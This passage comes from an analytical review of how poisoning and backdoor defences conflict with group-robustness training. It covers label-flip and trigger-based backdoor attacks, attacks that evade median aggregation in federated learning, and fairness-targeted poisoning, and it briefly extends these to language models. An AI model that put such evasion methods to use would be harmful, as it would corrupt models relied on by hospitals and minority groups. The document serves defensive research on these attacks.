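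The rarest group isn't always the most unusual one, however. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested several defenses on three medical datasets, each divided by the institution or region the data came from. In a heart disease dataset from four hospitals, the smallest hospital had only 30 training patients and sent the most unusual updates. The median gave it about half of an equal share of influence. In a skin lesion dataset, the largest center sent unusual updates and lost influence instead. A related rule, the geometric median, raised accuracy at the smallest center from 76.6% to 91.3%.

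The effect on the worst-served hospital also varied. With no attack, switching from a plain average to the median raised its accuracy from 66.6% to 69.8% on the heart data but lowered its score from 43.8% to 37.1% on the skin data. Malkani compared hospitals rather than groups that share a label and an attribute, and used simple linear models, so the results don't contradict the losses in "Like Oil and Water". They do suggest that such defenses penalize whatever is unusual, even when it makes up the majority of a dataset.

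*Fairis* (2026) points out that the median, trimmed mean and similar rules all assume that malicious updates are outliers, but attacks on a model's fairness can be designed to stay within the normal range. Using these rules can then increase the harm. In one of Malkani's tests on the heart data, a malicious hospital kept its updates within the normal spread, and the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median but only 0.3 under plain averaging.

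### Running EPIc and JTT together

If EPIc removes poisons and JTT helps rare groups, a developer might hope to get both benefits by combining them. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds with the backdoor attack. They first ran EPIc to get a list of suspected poisons, then ran JTT but didn't let it make extra copies of anything on the list. Stopping EPIc earlier gave a shorter list, with fewer poisons and fewer waterbirds on land. The results, in percent, were:

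| EPIc stopped at | Attack success | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 20.4 ± 5.9 | 78.0 ± 4.1 | 86.7 ± 1.2 |
| Epoch 3 | 14.8 ± 4.0 | 76.5 ± 3.8 | 91.9 ± 0.3 |
| Epoch 5 | 6.7 ± 1.7 | 73.4 ± 7.4 | 82.8 ± 7.3 |
| Epoch 7 | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 42.3 ± 6.6 | 93.4 ± 0.2 |
| Perfect filter | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 91.0 ± 0.4 |

Stopping at epoch 7 nearly eliminated the attack but lowered worst-group accuracy by 35.7 points, to 42.3%. EPIc reached 55.8% without JTT, so JTT no longer provided any benefit. This setting still had the highest overall accuracy in the table, so a developer who chose by that measure would pick it.

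"Like Oil and Water" calls the attempt unsuccessful, which is a little harsh for the middle setting. Stopping at epoch 5 cut attack success by two-thirds and lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.6 points, a drop within the variation between runs. Some developers would accept that trade, though the result is still far from that of the perfect filter, which would improve both measures.

Finding the middle setting would be difficult in practice. The authors could measure attack success because they had planted the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could at best measure worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. In this experiment, choosing a setting by that measure would favor not using EPIc at all. Stopping a little too late is also risky, since worst-group accuracy fell by 31 points between epochs 5 and 7.

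"Like Oil and Water" tests only this pairing, with one dataset and one attack. It doesn't test EPIc with GEORGE, or JTT with a filter based on something other than isolated gradients.

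## Can poison be told apart from rare but genuine data?

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues support their experiments with what they call an impossibility result: under certain assumptions, a rule that selects high-loss samples can't separate poison from a minority group. The result is narrower than its name suggests, and several methods use information it doesn't cover.

### Why the easiest images make the hardest poison

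The result concerns a task with two labels and two attribute values, such as Waterbirds. For the group with label *y* and attribute *a*, let *p* be the average probability that the first model gives to the correct label. The attacker takes images from this group and flips their label without altering the images. The probabilities of the two labels add up to 1, so the average probability of the poison's false label is

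$$p^{*}_{y,a}=1-p_{y,a}.$$

If the model gives images of landbirds on land a 95% probability of being landbirds, it gives the label "waterbird" only 5% on the same images. According to Lemma 4.1, the model gives the labels of poison made from the easiest group a lower average probability than the labels of any genuine group, which makes the poison the hardest to learn.

The lemma assumes that the easiest group's *p* is higher than the *p*\* of any poison. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues justify this by noting that a realistic attacker can plant only a few samples. The highest possible *p*\* belongs to poison made from the hardest group, so the assumption amounts to

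$$p_{\max}+p_{\min}>1.$$

The lemma's conclusion, 1 − *p*ₘₐₓ < *p*ₘᵢₙ, is the assumed inequality rearranged, so the lemma adds nothing to its assumption. The paper doesn't mention this. The argument therefore depends on whether the assumption is true of real models.

It appears to be true on CelebA. The paper gives each group's average loss without poison, and the loss on a sample is the negative logarithm of the probability of its label. A group's average probability must therefore be at least *e* raised to the power of minus its average loss:

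| Group the poison is made from | Average loss | Lowest possible average probability (calculated) | Backdoor success with JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 0.07 | 0.93 | 97.7% |
| Non-blond women | 0.16 | 0.85 | 97.4% |
| Blond women | 0.79 | 0.45 | 91.2% |
| Blond men | 1.90 | 0.15 | 0.1% |

The highest and lowest probabilities sum to at least 1.08, so the assumption holds narrowly. This check supposes that the losses come from JTT's first model, though the paper doesn't specify whether they do.

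The same arithmetic may explain why poison made from blond men failed. If a blond man was relabelled "non-blond", his false label could start with a probability as high as 0.85. The first model would then seldom predict a different label, so JTT would seldom copy his image.

### From averages to individual samples

A poison can be harder than a genuine sample on average while many individual poisons are easier. Theorem 4.2 limits how often that happens. It compares a random genuine sample with a random poison, and assumes that the probabilities of their labels are independent and have the same standard deviation σ. Their means are μ_c for the genuine group and μ_p for the poison. The genuine sample has the lower loss with probability greater than 1 − ε if

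$$\sigma\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}}-1}\;\cdot\;\frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{2}.$$

The proof uses the midpoint between the two means. If the poison's probability falls below the midpoint and the genuine sample's probability falls above it, the poison has the higher loss. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its mean in one direction, gives a minimum probability for each event. Because the two samples are independent, multiplying these minimums gives a minimum probability that both events occur.

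Suppose the genuine group has an average probability of 0.40 and the poison 0.05. For 90% certainty, σ must be at most about 0.041, so most samples within each set would need nearly the same probability. For 50% certainty, which is no better than chance, σ can be as high as 0.113.

The condition is stricter than necessary. Applying Cantelli's inequality once, to the difference between the two probabilities, would allow σ to be as high as 0.082 for 90% certainty and 0.247 for 50%.

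Even the looser condition may fail on CelebA. If the means are near the lowest values the losses allow, they are about 0.15 for blond men and 0.07 for poison made from non-blond men. For 50% certainty, σ could then be at most 0.026 under the theorem or 0.058 under the looser condition. But JTT left 3.3% of blond men unflagged in the backdoor test, so the first model gave each of them a probability above 0.5. Those men alone would push σ above 0.06. This estimate is rough, because it combines figures from different runs and the true means could be higher. Still, the experiments, in which JTT flagged nearly all the poison, are better evidence of the problem than the theorem.

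### Poisons and rules outside the theorem

The theorem covers poison with a flipped label and an unaltered image, as in the subpopulation attack. It doesn't cover the backdoor, because the trigger changes the image. Early in training, before the model has learned the trigger, it probably processes a landbird with a white square much like any other landbird, so the argument may hold approximately. The argument doesn't apply to gradient matching at all, because those poisons have correct labels.

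The theorem also covers only rules that boost every sample above some loss. If poison has a higher loss than genuine samples, such a rule will boost the poison too. But the same ordering would help a rule with an upper limit too, which could boost hard samples but ignore the very hardest. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues don't consider this possibility. JTT can't apply an upper limit in its present form, because it records only whether the first model was right or wrong about each sample.

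Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, had already built a method with such a limit. They started from a form of training that minimizes the average loss on the worst-served fraction of the data, without group labels. Their version first sets aside a small share ε of each batch, the samples with the highest losses, and then trains on the worst of the rest. It raised accuracy on the worst group in all three of their datasets:

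| Dataset | Ordinary training | Worst fraction | Worst fraction with upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal reoffending) | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

A second variant of the method improved CelebA by only 0.6 points, well within the uncertainty of the results.

Zhai and colleagues tested whether outliers were making training on the worst fraction of the data inaccurate and unstable. They repeatedly trained a model on COMPAS and deleted the samples with the highest loss, removing 1,000 of 5,049 in total. The method then became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made it much worse but barely harmed ordinary training. *Contextures* (2025), which describes the same procedure, acknowledges the objection that high-loss samples aren't necessarily outliers. Some of the deleted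 samples may have been genuine members of small groups.

These tests involved natural outliers and random label errors, not attacks. Against the CelebA backdoor, the limit would need to be very precise, because poison makes up 1.0% of the data and blond men 0.9%. Even if every poison had a higher loss than every blond man, setting aside 0.5% would miss half the poison, and setting aside 2% would also lose the blond men. Zhai and colleagues got their best worst-group accuracy on CelebA with a limit of 0.5%, which they found using a validation set with group labels. An attacker could also defeat the limit if the model learned the trigger quickly, because the poisons' losses would then fall below it.

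*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) reports a similar benefit in federated learning. Its method reduces the influence of suspected outliers and improved accuracy for a racial minority without lowering overall accuracy. It too was tested on unusual records rather than planted ones.

### What theory allows

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) proves that a method can sometimes handle an attacker and a change in the population together. The attacker inspects the training data and replaces a share ε of it with anything. The model must do well on the worst population within a set distance of the clean one. The method treats these two problems separately, whereas earlier methods often treated them as one, and it uses averages that a small share of planted points can't move far.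 The remaining error grows in proportion to √ε.

This applies to linear models, not to deep networks. It also measures how far the whole population shifts, rather than how well the model does on one rare group. If the group is no larger than the share of data an attacker may replace, a method that tolerates any such replacement can't be expected to protect that group.

*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves a much broader impossibility result than Theorem 4.2. On some tasks, an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data can force any learning algorithm to produce a biased model, however much data the algorithm has. The attacker can do this while leaving the model's overall accuracy optimal. The unavoidable bias is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarer group.

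Their measures of bias differ from worst-group accuracy, and the proof shows only that such tasks exist. Waterbirds may not be one of them. But the dependence on group size suggests that the settings in "Like Oil and Water" are especially difficult, since the poison is about as common as the smallest group. The proof covers every algorithm that has only the corrupted dataset, so a developer who wants a guarantee needs other information, such as a set of samples known to be clean.

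### Defenses that expect poison to be easy

Some defenses assume, contrary to EPIc, that models learn poison unusually fast. A backdoor trigger is a simple pattern, so a model that sees enough examples of it may learn it before learning to recognize birds. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues think such defenses would spare minority groups but fail against small attacks, because a model doesn't learn a trigger quickly from a few examples. They didn't test this, but their results give it some support, since JTT's first model misclassified almost all of the poison.

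JTT might make poison easier to detect by turning a small attack into a larger one. Once it has copied each poison 100 times, its second model may learn the trigger quickly, and a defense that monitored the second model could detect this. But JTT copies the waterbirds on land just as often, so the second model may learn them quickly too. Only an experiment could show whether the model learns the two at different enough speeds for a defense to tell them apart.

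### Small sets of trusted data

A third family of defenses compares the training data with a small set of trusted samples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues discuss defenses that use between 10 and 1,000 of these samples. They expect these defenses to delete minority samples too, because a trusted set with the same mix of groups as the training data would contain too few of them. A random set of 1,000 Waterbirds images would include about 12 waterbirds on land, and a random set of ten would have an 89% chance of including none.

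The obvious remedy is a trusted set with equal numbers of samples from each group. "Like Oil and Water" describes this as promising but cites research suggesting that it's hard to keep such a set free of poison and to collect enough labelled minority samples.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* uses a trusted set to decide how much weight each training sample gets. The method first learns how to represent images from data without group labels. It then estimates how giving each training sample more weight would change the model's loss on each group in the trusted set, adjusts the weights accordingly, and retrains the last layer, repeating this cycle several times. A sample gets more weight if it improves the model on trusted samples from groups where the model performs poorly, not merely because the sample is difficult.

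This should work against many flipped labels. A landbird on land labelled "waterbird" trains the model to misclassify trusted landbirds on land, while a real waterbird on land doesn't do so as directly. A backdoor could be harder to catch, because if the model represents the white square separately from the bird, the poison may do little harm to trusted images, none of which have the square. The method's tests with mislabelled data don't show whether it would catch a backdoor like this.

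Developers who use JTT already have a validation set with group labels, which provides some of the data these methods need. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used that set to choose among models for both JTT and EPIc, but not to decide which samples to boost or delete. A developer could use part of the set for that decision, though the smallest group might then have too few images left to choose among models reliably.

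### Filters that take groups into account

A filter with access to group labels can compare each sample with others from the same group. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a defense called Robust Fair Classification. For every combination of class and group, the defense finds the direction in which the samples vary most and marks those at either extreme as possible poison. It then removes one set of marked samples at a time, retrains the model, and checks accuracy and fairness on a clean validation set.

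Xu and colleagues designed this defense after ordinary filters failed against their own attack on models trained to be fair. Without a defense, 10% poison in a census dataset lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 76.8%. With one ordinary filter, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 65.5%, so the filter made the damage worse. The poisons were close to genuine samples of the same class but stood out from those that also shared their group. The new defense gave better accuracy and fairness than the alternatives on two datasets.

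Such a filter would no longer flag a waterbird on land merely because most waterbirds are on water. But the poison in "Like Oil and Water" would be in the same subset, making up about 46% of its images on Waterbirds and slightly more than half on CelebA. A filter can't treat half of a group as outliers. It might still detect two clusters, but the clean validation set would then be needed to identify the genuine one.

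Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, are more optimistic about combining filters with fairness. They agree that filters can flag too many minority records, but list two kinds of correction from earlier work. One adjusts outlier scores to account for a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. The other trains the outlier detector so that its scores are as unrelated to that attribute as possible.

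Both corrections need the attribute labels that JTT and GEORGE are designed to do without, so the survey doesn't contradict the pessimism of "Like Oil and Water". The corrections could also help an attacker, because a filter that removed fewer waterbirds on land would also remove less poison disguised as them.

Duddu and colleagues left filters out of their experiments because earlier work had found that attackers could get around them. Their closest test combined a fairness penalty during training with pruning, which removes parts of a finished model that seem to respond to poison. On face photographs, 10% of them poisoned, the combination reduced the gap in error rates between men and women from 28.1 to 2.7 percentage points. It also reduced the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 20.2 ± 39.9%. That average and spread over five runs would arise if the attack failed in four runs and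 nearly always succeeded in the fifth. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 66.7%, though pruning alone lowered it about as much.

One proposed flowchart predicts whether two defenses will conflict, based on when each acts and whether the later one undoes the work of the earlier one. After some tuning of the defenses, it reached 86% accuracy on 30 combinations, with compatible and conflicting pairs weighted equally. It has no step for two methods that use the same signal for opposite purposes. If EPIc and JTT both count as changes to particular training records, the flowchart would probably classify them as compatible, even though their combination worked poorly on Waterbirds.

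### Benchmarks with one measure

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues partly blame the problem on how researchers measure progress. A typical benchmark measures one quality, so papers on group robustness report worst-group accuracy on clean data and papers on poisoning report attack success and average accuracy, neither of which would reveal the conflict.

Attackers can exploit this. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) presents an attack that makes a model unfair while largely preserving its overall accuracy. The attack uses a stand-in model to find people whose predicted outcome doesn't match their sensitive attribute, then adds copies of their records to the training data, with labels that do match. A model trained on this data relies more on the attribute. Chan and Tong note that the attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the targeted group.

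Adding worst-group accuracy to a benchmark would help with such an attack, but not with the CelebA backdoor, which barely changed that measure. Researchers can solve this by planting their own poison and measuring all three results together. Even then, good benchmark results are only indirect evidence that a particular model is safe from an unknown attacker.

### From image classifiers to language models

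The evidence from text is limited and comes from classifiers. It includes the AFR test, which was probably on sentence pairs, and Zhai and colleagues' CivilComments results with BERT, an early language model. On CivilComments, training on the worst fraction of examples gave no benefit until they excluded those with the highest losses, which suggests that outliers cause problems in text as well.

Related methods are already used on larger models. Li and colleagues cite work that applies distributionally robust optimization, the family that includes group DRO, to pretraining, fine-tuning and aligning language models. They also warn that some versions give extra weight to extreme data points.

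It's reasonable to infer that a method that boosts high-loss text could boost planted text along with rare dialects or specialist subjects, and that a filter for unusual text could remove all of them. But the lemma doesn't carry over directly, because a model that predicts the next word chooses among thousands of options and an attacker doesn't need to flip a label. Planted text could be fluent and easy to predict, in which case the method wouldn't boost it and the filter wouldn't remove it. The size of the effect would also depend on how much weight the method added.
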